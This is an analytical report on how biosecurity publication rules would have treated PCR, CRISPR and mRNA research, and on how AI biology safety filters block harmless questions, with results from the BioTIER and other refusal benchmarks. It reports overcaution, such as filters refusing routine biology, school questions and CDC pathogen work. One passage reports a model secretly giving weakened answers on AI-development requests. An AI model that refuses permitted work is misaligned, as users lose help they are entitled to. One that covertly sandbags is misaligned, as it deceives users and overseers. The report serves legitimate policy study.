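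Older wording in US policy weighs against that reading. According to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, the 2012 policy on dual-use research covered results that could be "directly misapplied" to pose a significant threat. Altering a pathogen with an editing tool requires a further experiment, so a reviewer could reasonably have said that the threat was not direct.

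Under the cumulative rule, CRISPR raises the same problem as PCR. Scientists had already been changing the genes of microbes for decades. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) describes the most common earlier editing methods as difficult and slow, and compares CRISPR to the find-and-replace function in a word processor. If that is right, CRISPR saved a great deal of work without supplying a missing piece. It therefore passes a rule that counts missing pieces, but might fail one that adds up the remaining work.

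### The 2016 threat assessment

On 9 February 2016, four years after the Jinek paper, US Director of National Intelligence James Clapper presented his annual review of threats to a Senate committee. *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Clapper, 2016) placed genome editing in the chapter on weapons of mass destruction, after entries on North Korea, China's nuclear forces, a Russian cruise missile, chemical weapons in Syria and Iraq, and Iran's nuclear programme.

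The entry is four sentences long and does not mention CRISPR by name. Clapper wrote that genome editing research in countries with different regulatory or ethical standards "probably increases the risk" of harmful biological agents or products. He added that because the technology was cheap, widespread and developing quickly, deliberate or unintentional misuse might have far-reaching economic and national security consequences. His third sentence concerned inheritable changes to human embryos, eggs and sperm, which is an ethical controversy rather than a weapons capability. In the fourth, he acknowledged that technical limitations would probably continue to frustrate researchers.

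Clapper named no weapons programme and did not propose to restrict any research. His assessment was a judgement about proximity, not a rule. Two of the reasons he gave, low cost and speed, concern how much work remains rather than what knowledge is missing.

Experts were divided, including some interviewed by MIT Technology Review, whose comments Gizmodo repeated. Daniel Gerstein of the RAND Corporation, a former homeland security official, worried about somebody developing a potent pathogen and about a catastrophic accident. The risk of an accident is a biosafety concern and would not justify listing genome editing beside nuclear weapons. Piers Millett, a former official of the Biological Weapons Convention, called the listing "a surprise", because a weapon-maker would still have to master many other technologies.

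Two years later, Millett explained his view more fully in *Genome Editing and the Future of Biowarfare* (Gronlund 2018), an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. He said he would have been comfortable with a general warning about biotechnology, but did not understand why the intelligence community had singled out one tool. He thought that for the time being, genome editing mainly made it easier, faster, cheaper and more reliable to do what older methods could already do. He also thought that states were the most likely to misuse it. US intelligence nonetheless listed genome editing again in 2017 and 2022.

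The European Academies Science Advisory Council had taken a similar view in a report summarised in *Genome editing and biosecurity* (2017), a background paper from Biosecure, a consultancy that employed Millett. The council said that editing "merely augments and simplifies technology already available" for modifying microbes, and doubted how far it raised new concerns about weapons. It did see one specific problem, that investigators might find it harder to tell a deliberate outbreak from a natural one.

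Clapper and the academies largely agreed that the technology made existing work easier. Clapper treated the saving in effort as a threat, whereas the academies asked whether the technology let anyone do something new. Whoever writes a cumulative rule has to choose between these approaches before a tester can apply the rule to CRISPR, and neither is obviously wrong. An ability is more dangerous when a small team can acquire it in a month than when it takes a large laboratory five years.

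Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected to this whole style of prediction. They noted that in 1986 Douglas Feith, a US defence official, had told Congress that biotechnology meant "new and better biological weapons" for any country prepared to break the ban. They found little evidence that any state or terrorist group had used the new techniques to make such weapons in the three decades since, and the Soviet programme had run into technical and organisational trouble when it tried. Their history is a useful corrective, but the Soviet case also weakens it, because outsiders knew little about that programme for years.

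Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argued that CRISPR was harder to use than its publicity suggested, because it sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place and laboratories struggled to reproduce one another's results. One of their main examples was a 2017 report of nearly 1,400 unexpected single-letter mutations in mice treated with CRISPR. As they note, the journal retracted the report in April 2018 because the experiment lacked important controls. Unwanted cuts are a serious problem for doctors, but evidence from mice is little help in judging how easily someone could edit a microbe.

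Kirkpatrick, Koblentz and colleagues took the threat more seriously in *Editing Biosecurity* (2018). They called CRISPR a "generative" technology, meaning that people with different aims and skills can adapt it to tasks its inventors never considered. They thought it could lead to new kinds of biological weapon, but found that even states would face significant barriers to misusing it in the near term. Vogel, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Millett all took part in workshops for the same study, so the published reaction comes from a fairly small group of specialists who knew one another's arguments.

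For a retrospective test, the timing of Clapper's warning matters more than who was right. By February 2016, laboratories around the world were using CRISPR, and several companies had formed to exploit it. A ban on publishing the method in response to his warning would have come more than three years too late to keep anything secret.

### Getting RNA into cells

The idea behind mRNA vaccines is much older than the vaccines. In 1978 scientists used tiny fatty bubbles to carry messenger RNA into animal cells, which then made the protein it encoded. In 1990 Jon Wolff and colleagues injected RNA into the muscles of mice and found the encoded protein there. Three years later a French group gave mice RNA for one influenza protein, and the mice developed an immune response to that protein.

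None of these experiments needed a listed agent. RNA for a single protein cannot grow into a virus or spread to another animal, so on a normal reading the experiments do not fall under the outcome-based rule either. The obstacles were practical. RNA breaks down quickly, and laboratory-made RNA often set off inflammation because cells treat unfamiliar RNA as a sign of infection.

Katalin Karikó, Drew Weissman and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania found a way around the second problem in 2005. RNA taken from animal cells often contains chemically modified letters, and most of it provoked a weaker immune response than RNA made in the laboratory. When the researchers put modified letters into their own RNA and exposed immune cells to it, the cells released much less of the substances that cause inflammation. The modified RNA avoided activating Toll-like receptors, sensors that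 help start an immune response.

The remaining step was delivery. Over the following years several groups developed better lipid particles, fatty droplets that protect RNA and help it into cells. A medicine that used them to deliver a different kind of RNA won US approval in 2018. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus, and in December regulators authorised two mRNA vaccines against it. Both used lipid particles to carry RNA with a modified letter.

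The agent-list rule could not have stopped the vaccine designers, because the virus was new and was not on any list when they started. They needed only its published sequence to design the RNA, but other scientists had to work with the live virus to test the vaccine.

### Would an immunity criterion have caught the 2005 paper?

The July 2026 ban, set out in the U.S. government's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), includes "disrupting beneficial immunological response" among its seven outcomes. A reviewer who went by key words would have flagged Karikó and Weissman's paper, *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-Like Receptors*, from its title alone.

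The case for blocking the paper is stronger than it sounds. The immune response that modified RNA avoids warns the body that a virus has arrived. Many dangerous viruses carry their genes as RNA, and the paper explained how foreign RNA can escape detection, an effect the researchers were looking for. Four years earlier, the mousepox experiment had shown that interfering with immunity could make a virus deadly even to vaccinated animals. The Fink report had since put vaccine resistance and evasion of detection on its list. Of the papers in these three histories, this one is the most likely to have had a reviewer already worried about the relevant danger.

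The first question is whether the research involves a biological agent. Under a narrow reading, Karikó and Weissman's paper does not and so avoids being flagged, because they changed the chemistry of RNA molecules that could neither reproduce nor cause disease. In the mousepox experiment, scientists altered a live virus, and the altered virus overcame immunity. A criterion limited to changes in a harmful agent therefore separates the two cases correctly if the reviewer knows the results.

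The biology supports the narrow reading. The modification changes the molecule's chemistry but not its genetic message. When a virus multiplies, the cell supplies unmodified nucleotides for the new copies, so a modification added in the laboratory would not be passed on. A reviewer in 2005 could have worked this out without knowing about the later vaccines. It would also have been hard to argue that the finding, as it stood, could have serious consequences for society.

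The broad reading would cover much more than vaccines. Transplant patients take drugs that suppress a beneficial immune response so that their bodies accept a new organ. Research on those drugs also explains how to weaken people's defences, but no sensible policy would treat all of it as weapons work.

The 2024 policy made this mistake less likely. Its main category also required a listed agent or toxin, according to the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, so plain modified RNA would have fallen outside it without any discussion of immunity. Now that the list is gone, more depends on how a reviewer understands "biological agent".

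The narrow reading, which requires a pathogen, protects the research behind mRNA vaccines, but it would also miss a kind of threat that Kirkpatrick and colleagues warned about. They wrote that some future threats might involve genetic material and a means of delivering it, with no pathogen at all. On that view, lipid particles deserve more suspicion than the 2005 paper, because they make genetic material more stable and carry it into cells. A reviewer could describe both effects in the language of the 2026 policy, which lists greater stability and spread.

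A clause for weighing benefits would have been more useful here than it was for NMR. Karikó and Weissman suggested in 2005 that their finding could guide the design of RNA medicines, and other researchers were already testing RNA vaccines in animals. Anyone applying the clause then could have weighed a plausible medical use against a remote risk, though they could not have foreseen a pandemic vaccine.

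### Wording, dates and responsibility for later uses

Reviewers under the 2026 policy have a reason to prefer the broad reading even if its drafters intended the narrow one. Mondaq warns that if their certifications are wrong, institutions could lose funding, become ineligible for up to five years, and face claims under the law against defrauding the government. An official therefore risks much more by passing a dangerous paper, which could lose the university its grants, than by sending a harmless one for review, which only takes some time. Anyone testing a rule like this who assumes that reviewers will apply it calmly and literally will probably underestimate how much research it would stop.

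The date of judgement matters most for the cumulative rule. PCR passes in 1985 but may fail once laboratories are building viruses from their sequences. The date of the discovery is also arguable, since Kleppe and Khorana described repeated copying in 1971, Mullis had his idea in 1983 and Cetus published in 1985. Someone who wants to show that a rule would have been harmless can therefore pick the earliest date, while a critic can pick a later one.

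The hardest choice is whether to judge a general tool by everything people later do with it. The European academies wanted policy to focus on prospective applications rather than the editing procedure itself. This fits the histories of PCR and CRISPR well, because both tools had far more harmless uses than dangerous ones, and a regulator can still forbid a particular experiment. But restrictions on use can be hard to enforce. A few people can decide what happens to a tool before publication, but once thousands of laboratories have it, restrictions work only if nearly all of them comply. This objection is serious because, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues emphasise, CRISPR spread quickly to new users.

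But it is hard to count a tool's later uses against it consistently. If the rebuilding of viruses counts against PCR, it also counts against Khorana's copying idea and the chemistry that made primers possible. A tester can exclude Brock's bacterium only on the technical ground that PCR already worked, slowly, without the bacterium's enzyme. A reviewer would have to decide which contributions to count before knowing which uses would matter.

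The table gives a verdict on each step. No published source seems to have applied these rules to these results, so the verdicts are this report's own interpretation. "Narrow" means that the experiment itself must change a harmful agent in one of the listed ways. "Broad" means that the knowledge need only help somebody make such a change. The cumulative rule appears twice, first counting the missing pieces based on what was known at the time, then adding up the remaining work with knowledge of later uses. The broad reading changes the outcome for four of the thirteen steps, and counting later uses against tools could change it for five.

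| Step | Agent list | Outcomes, narrow | Outcomes, broad | Cumulative, at the time | Cumulative, later uses charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-loving bacteria, 1969 | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Idea of copying DNA, 1971 | passes | passes | passes | passes | may block |
| First PCR paper, 1985 | passes | passes | passes | passes | may block |
| PCR with heat-stable enzyme, 1988 | passes | passes | passes | passes | may block |
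| CRISPR repeats, 1987 | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Mojica's link to viruses, 2005 | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Spacers in plague strains, 2005 | registration | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Immunity in yoghurt bacteria, 2007 | passes | passes | review | passes | passes |
| Programmable cutting with Cas9, 2012 | passes | passes | review | passes | may block |
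| RNA injected into mice, 1990 | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Modified RNA, 2005 | passes | passes | blocks | passes | passes |
| Lipid particles for RNA, by 2018 | passes | passes | review | passes | may block |
| COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

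## AI biology filters tested on harmless questions

No official ruled on PCR or modified RNA, so the verdicts on them are guesses about how someone would have interpreted a rule. AI companies now apply similar rules automatically to users' biology questions, and testers can try these filters on settled science. These tests can show whether a filter withholds known science from a user, but not whether it would have prevented the original discovery.

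### What a filter reads and what the user sees

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filters biology content with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what a user asks the main model to do and what the main model writes. A classifier either allows or blocks the content. Anthropic's staff write a list of rules, which they call the classifier's constitution, and use it to develop the classifier's training examples.

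The response to a blocked prompt depends on the product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the process for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Classifiers screened each prompt before it reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged prompts went to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Other users could get a refusal. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable redirected biology questions openly but gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user.

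A cumulative rule would pass every fact in a textbook because those facts are already public. A filter can block the same facts because filters are meant to limit what one person can do with a very capable assistant. The relevant distance is between that user and the weapon, and the company usually doesn't know how much the user already knows.

### Why Anthropic started wide

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) says that the company "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". Its own assessments showed that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and could give somebody building a weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. Because a precise classifier takes a long time to train and test, Anthropic could either release the model with a crude filter or withhold it for weeks or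 months from everybody, including people with no interest in biology.

Anthropic illustrates the filter with a line running from clearly benign requests, through dual-use ones, to clearly harmful ones. It sets the classifier's threshold some way into the benign side, so the filter also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. This margin was very large at launch. For the August update, staff rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

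Anthropic reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model takes over, by about 85 per cent in its own testing. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a laboratory result, discuss symptoms or explain a biology lesson, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

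If the launch filter blocked almost every biology question, the 85 per cent fall in blocking would still leave roughly one in seven blocked, assuming that people kept asking the same mix of questions. The change mostly helped patients, students and clinicians, and virologists may have noticed no difference.

### Captopril

Anthropic cites the development of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, as an example of legitimate work that looks dangerous. To develop the drug, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner could ask identical questions about such a toxin. Anthropic also cites live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

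Captopril would make a good addition to the list of landmark discoveries. On this report's reading of the categories Anthropic published in August, isolating the components of the venom that led to captopril counts as toxicology, and designing a drug that imitates one of them counts as molecular design, so Fable 5 would pass both jobs to Opus 5. Fable 5 would probably still answer a patient who asks about captopril's side effects. The revised filter would therefore let people use the discovery but withhold the best available help from anyone doing the kind of research that produced it.

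Anthropic addresses this problem by varying the rule by user. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and that biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program. The select agent rules work similarly, by registering the people who may handle a dangerous organism. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable still blocks most biology research tasks for everyone else, although Anthropic recorded about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version.

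### BioTIER

Outsiders have built several tests of these filters. The most careful is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts by hand and sorted them into three tiers. Every prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review.

| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the most dangerous topics | No general user |
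| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Dual-use research with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including basic questions about risky subjects | Everybody |

A model's refuse score is the share of the 398 prompts in the first two tiers that it declines to answer. Its permit score is the share of the other 144 that it answers. A model that refused everything would get a perfect refuse score and a permit score of zero, so neither score is informative alone. The team put each prompt to 52 models ten times. A jury of three AI models graded most of the responses on whether they contained what the user had asked for, not on whether they were correct.

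Refuse scores ranged from 5.6 to 96.4 per cent. Most permit scores were above 98 per cent, so wrongly refusing harmless biology was a problem in only a few models, nearly all Anthropic's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refuse score and the lowest permit score, 76.3 per cent.

Marshall and colleagues found that the worst-performing filters made most of their errors on subjects close to the boundary, such as general questions about virology or biosafety, rather than across biology as a whole. This is only mildly reassuring for a retrospective test. Karikó and Weissman's paper on modified RNA was hard to judge because it was also close to a boundary.

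A filter can become stricter without blocking more harmless questions. Between May and July 2026, the refuse score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while its permit score changed by no more than about two points. However, more than a third of the prompts used for the refuse score are ones that SecureBio thinks verified scientists should be able to ask, so a model with a perfect score would also refuse legitimate research questions from anyone without special access.

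SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the permit score of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 37.3 per cent on 29 October to 56.7 per cent on 5 November, or from about 54 of the 144 harmless prompts answered to about 82. The model's refuse score stayed near 99 per cent. Even the higher permit score is well below that of the worst model in the original study. Over roughly the same weeks, the refuse score of xAI's Grok 4.7 on dangerous prompts fell from 88.5 to about 80 per cent.

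SecureBio attributes both changes to blocks by the companies' systems, not to refusals by the models themselves. A company can therefore change its blocking threshold without releasing a new model, so any claim about what a filter blocks needs a date.

### Tests built from published research

BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly short questions. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a retrospective test because it takes 61 "Routine" tasks from published research. In one, an AI agent has to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, much as scientists do when developing antivenom. The team tested 16 pairings of a model with software that lets it work through a task in several steps.

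The combinations refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the Routine tasks. In most cases the provider's filter blocked the request before the model processed it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, the filter stopped 40 per cent of the tasks and the model declined another 4 per cent.

GPT-5.5 had answered about 98 per cent or more of BioTIER's harmless prompts. The two results are compatible because the two tests use different definitions of harmless. BioTIER's third tier contains only biology that its designers think everybody should have, whereas the Routine tasks are real research and often dual-use. Wintermute and colleagues say that a perfect agent might refuse some of them, and add that a company refusing such a task is stricter than the journals that published the methods.

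The same study included 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard, and nearly every combination refused these less often than the legitimate ones. This partly reflects the study's design, since the legitimate tasks were full of words like "pathogen" and the fictional ones were written to look innocent. Combinations that refused many tasks of one kind also refused many of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to vocabulary rather than the underlying biology. They may be right, but differences in where companies set their thresholds would produce a similar correlation. Several members of the team work for biotechnology companies, which would benefit from more permissive models.

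In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried to separate vocabulary from risk. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts that differ only in the target. One set asks for a protein that binds to a human protein, then to one from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin on the US select agent list. Given the same prompts, 19 models refused between 0.1 and 94.6 per cent of them.

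Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at telling the tiers apart. Grok 4.20 distinguished them best but ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished them much less well than earlier versions did, and was no better at catching dual-use prompts. The test's weakness is that its risk labels come mostly from official lists and safety levels. A protein that binds tightly to a toxin might well be the start of an antidote, but the benchmark counts a request for one as dual-use because the toxin is on a list. Weidener and colleagues also work for a company that builds research tools.

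*Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73 per cent of the test questions, while a Mistral model answered them all. This adds little evidence about current biology filters, because 86 per cent of the questions concerned controlled substances and newer models have since replaced all four that were tested.

### Small trials and anecdotes

The most striking numbers come from the weakest sources. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a self-published test with no named author or date, reports that Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic collection. The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

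Eleven of the 43 blocked questions were in virology, where the tester had expected blocks. The other 32 were among 45 questions in school biology, college chemistry and college medicine, a block rate of 71 per cent. The overall rate of 36 per cent therefore reflects the mix of subjects more than the filter. The user saw an error message instead of an answer from a weaker model. The results fit Anthropic's statement that it launched with nearly all biology blocked, but they are probably out of date since its August update.

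In September, Constantinides and Quick asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, helps remove human DNA from patients' samples so that laboratories can look for microbes (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, 2026). Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and four models with openly published weights answered. One question, which Quick wrote and graded himself, can't establish how often such refusals happen, but it shows that a filter was still stopping ordinary diagnostic research three months after Fable's launch, and that the newer Opus model was stricter.

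Digital Trends, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, says that Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with pathogen work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. If accurate, this is the most serious consequence in any of these accounts, but the summary omits which model the researchers were using, what they asked and how much time they lost. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* repeats a complaint by the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. This is even weaker evidence, because one such post can't show how often this happened or whether the word alone triggered the flag.

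### From a withheld answer to a lost discovery

All these tests use existing science. A student who can't ask Fable 5 about giraffes can open a textbook, and a scientist can ask Opus 5. They lose some time and perhaps get a worse answer. For a new discovery, no textbook has the answer, but a scientist whose question is filtered can still work without an AI model, as Ishino and Mullis did.

Among the landmark discoveries, Fable 5's launch filter would have blocked most questions about copying DNA, bacterial immunity or messenger RNA. It might also have blocked questions about NMR, since one of the blocked chemistry questions was why infrared spectroscopy is useful for working out the structure of molecules, and chemists use NMR for the same purpose. Blocking these questions would have prevented the discoveries only if the scientists had depended on the model for a step they couldn't take in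 any other way.

Such dependence is becoming more plausible. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model runs a chain of design programs, a refusal at any step stops the whole chain. A researcher who has handed the entire project to the model may have no easy way to continue by hand.

A proper retrospective test of a filter would start with a description of a past problem as its discoverer could have written it. Ishino, for instance, would have asked about oddly regular repeats next to an *E. coli* gene, without mentioning CRISPR or editing. The tester would then run the filter on that request and on each later step. None of these benchmarks does this, although it would take fairly little effort.

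### The dispute over false positives

Anthropic defends its false positives on the grounds that blocking a student causes annoyance, while a successful biological attack could be catastrophic. The company also argues that capable attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so a filter that allows everyone who plausibly appears to be a scientist will let some attackers through. It cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

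The argument justifies some safety margin, but not a particular width. Anthropic's update is evidence that its first margin was wider than necessary, since the company removed most of the fallbacks and says the new filter still generally catches what it should. OpenAI seems to have weighed the tradeoff differently. According to Digital Trends, its executives were reluctant to have models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on them.

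The fullest objection is *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist that Cremieux published in June 2026, before Anthropic narrowed the filter. The biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict a new technology must show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits, and that Anthropic has not shown this. The biologist also warns that governments might legally require the launch filter on every new model, which would stop people asking about their own health or their coursework.

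Its main scientific argument is that progress in biology depends more on slow experiments than on intelligence. Even a model that reasons brilliantly would still need laboratory work, so the biologist expects dangerous abilities to arrive gradually enough for society to respond. A randomised trial described by Marshall and colleagues offers some support, since help from AI models did not significantly improve novices' overall success with virology-related laboratory work. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and so many people in both groups failed that it could easily have missed a real effect.

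If experiments hold biology back, then withholding a clever assistant harms science less than the biologist fears, but it is also hard to maintain that such models could save millions of lives. Anthropic has the opposite problem, because the more it stresses what Fable 5 could do for medicine, the more benefit it implies its filter blocks.

The biologist has a stronger case in complaining that nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the tests on which it bases its claims of danger. The post reports several mistakes in a biology benchmark that Anthropic did release, including a question about a human organ that used data from mouse genes. That benchmark measures skill in data analysis, not danger, so the mistakes are only indirect evidence about the secret tests. The post also carries an advertisement for Mechanize, which sells training material to AI developers, and quotes Mechanize's essays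 with approval.

Publishing Anthropic's secret tests would settle how good they are, but some presumably contain the kind of information the filter is meant to withhold. Wintermute and colleagues restrict access to most of their tasks for a similar reason. Anthropic could instead let independent biologists examine the tests in confidence and publish their assessments.

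## What follows when research is blocked

A scientist who gets a refusal from one AI model can ask another. Similarly, when a rule blocks one piece of research, the discovery can usually still be made through other research. The harm from a block therefore depends on how late the result would have arrived and who would have had it first.

### Working out the delay

Nobody can observe the date on which somebody else would have made a discovery, so a tester has to assign probabilities to several possible dates. Suppose that after a block there is a 0.7 chance that another route supplies the result in two years, and a 0.3 chance that it takes ten. The expected counterfactual delay is:

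0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 years

The world would wait either two years or ten, but the average of 4.4 years is the right figure for adding up losses over many discoveries. If a discovery brings the same benefit every year, the expected loss is 4.4 years of that benefit.

The slow route is less likely than the fast one, but it contributes three of the 4.4 years of expected delay. Doubling the slow route to 20 years raises the expected delay to 7.4 years, while doubling the fast route to four years raises it only to 5.8. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the possibility that testers know least about. If there is any chance that the discovery would never have been made, the average delay is infinite unless the tester caps it at some number of years. With a 0.05 chance of "never", counted as 50 years and taken from the slow route's share, the expected delay is 6.4 years.

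The delay depends as much on how many laboratories the rule stops as on how difficult the science is. Suppose six equally good laboratories are seeking the same result, and each would need ten years on average alone. If success comes at random and at a steady rate, five laboratories need two years on average. The expected delay is therefore two years if the rule stops only the laboratory that got there first, and ten years if it stops five of the six. The 0.7 and 0.3 in the earlier example could be a tester's guess about whether other countries would copy the rule.

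As with NMR and the medical scanner, delaying one step of research doesn't always delay its medical use. A two-year block on Karikó and Weissman's 2005 paper on modified RNA could have delayed the first COVID-19 vaccines until December 2022, which could have led to an enormous number of additional deaths. It could also have had almost no effect, because the lipid particles took many more years to develop anyway.

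### How often scientists repeat each other's discoveries

The main reason to expect short delays is that scientists often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 cases. Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that thousands were on record. He took this to suggest that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

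Two years earlier, Merton had made the bolder claim that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog post about his work. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English scientist. Many of Cavendish's findings were still unknown when he died, and others rediscovered them. He had in effect blocked his own publications, so his case resembles a publication ban more closely than most. Merton also thought that geniuses speed science up, because each does the work of many lesser scientists. A rule that stopped a genius would therefore cause a longer delay than one that stopped an average researcher.

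A list of repeated discoveries can't show that discovery is inevitable, because it leaves out the discoveries that nobody made. Suppose each possible discovery has one finder on average, and luck alone decides how many it gets. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such random counts, then implies that about 37 per cent of possible discoveries have no finder, 37 per cent have one and 26 per cent have two or more. Historians would see that about two-fifths of known discoveries had more than one finder, and might conclude that discovery is inevitable, even though more than a third of possible discoveries were never made.

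Merton's condition that researchers be paying attention to the problem is also easy to overlook. It held for nuclear resonance in 1945, but hardly anyone was looking for odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987.

The histories of the landmark discoveries give some actual intervals. The last column is this report's own reading. It matters because a second researcher can't make a blocked discovery if the same rule stops them too.

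| Result | Next finder | Interval | Would one country's rule have stopped both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance in solids and liquids, 1945 | Bloch's group at Stanford | About a month | Yes, both were American |
| CRISPR repeats, 1987 | Mojica in Spain | Several years | No |
| CRISPR spacers matched to viruses, 2005 | Two other groups | Less than a year | Probably not |
| Repeated copying of DNA, 1971 | Mullis in California | 12 years | Yes, both worked in the US |

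The last row counts only if Mullis reached the idea independently. The intervals run from a month to 12 years, a range wide enough to support nearly any estimate a tester would like to make. In the insulin race, the alternative was another method, Genentech's artificial genes, which the strict rules on human DNA did not cover. Alternative methods are harder to find in the historical record because people rarely develop them when the first method is allowed.

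### Public-key cryptography

The best-known secret discovery that outsiders later made themselves is public-key cryptography. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need because each person can publish one key for locking messages and keep a different, private key for unlocking them.

James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a way for two strangers to agree on a key in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997.

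By the time GCHQ disclosed this work in 1997, academics had already published the same ideas. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea in 1976, along with a method of key agreement much like Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a system essentially the same as Cocks's. The public therefore got the idea about six years after Ellis and the practical method about four years after Cocks. If everyone had waited for GCHQ, the practical method would have reached the public 24 years after Cocks found it, and much of the early commercial internet would have lacked it.

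The case illustrates Merton's argument well, but it is a poor basis for an average. People know about it because outsiders succeeded and the agency later released its papers. A secret discovery that nobody repeated might still be secret, and no list of multiple discoveries would include it.

### Smaller costs and smaller benefits

Critics of hazard-proximity rules sometimes argue that a ban is pointless because somebody else will find the result anyway. Defenders can use the same fact to argue that a ban does little harm to science. Both are right, so the likelihood of independent discovery gives little reason to favor either side.

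Let B be the yearly benefit of having a result in public and H the expected yearly harm. If a block delays both by D years, its net value is:

D × (H − B)

The delay D changes the size of the net effect of blocking a result, but not its sign. If the result does more good than harm, blocking it is a mistake whether the delay is two years or twenty, though a shorter delay makes the mistake smaller. Likewise, a justified block protects people only until someone else finds the result.

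The symmetry breaks down when the delay for the weapon-maker, D₁, differs from the delay for everybody else, D₂. The net value is then D₁H − D₂B. Suppose a government laboratory secretly rediscovers the result after two years, while open science, which obeys the rule, needs ten. The block then averts two years of harm but loses ten years of benefit. GCHQ's work shows that a government can be several years ahead without outsiders knowing. Conversely, D₁ may be longer than D₂ if the people seeking a weapon are less able than the scientists whose work they would copy. Wartime secrecy over fission may have helped in this way, because German physicists had to measure carbon for themselves and got it wrong.

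The formula also gives a year of delay the same value however people use it. If officials use the time to develop a treatment or better detection, a two-year block can reduce harm long after it ends. This benefit depends on somebody doing the defensive research, which a broad rule may well block too.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

Scholars have measured some effects of actual government restrictions on research, which nobody can do for a hypothetical history without PCR. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared US research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after those two laws tightened the select agent rules. Its comparison was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and that the rules don't cover.

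Both restricted fields grew after the laws, with more papers published each year and more institutions taking part, but productivity per dollar fell sharply. The paper counts below come from Morse's review of the study (*Pathogen Security*, 2015), and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper before | After | Increase in cost |
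|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
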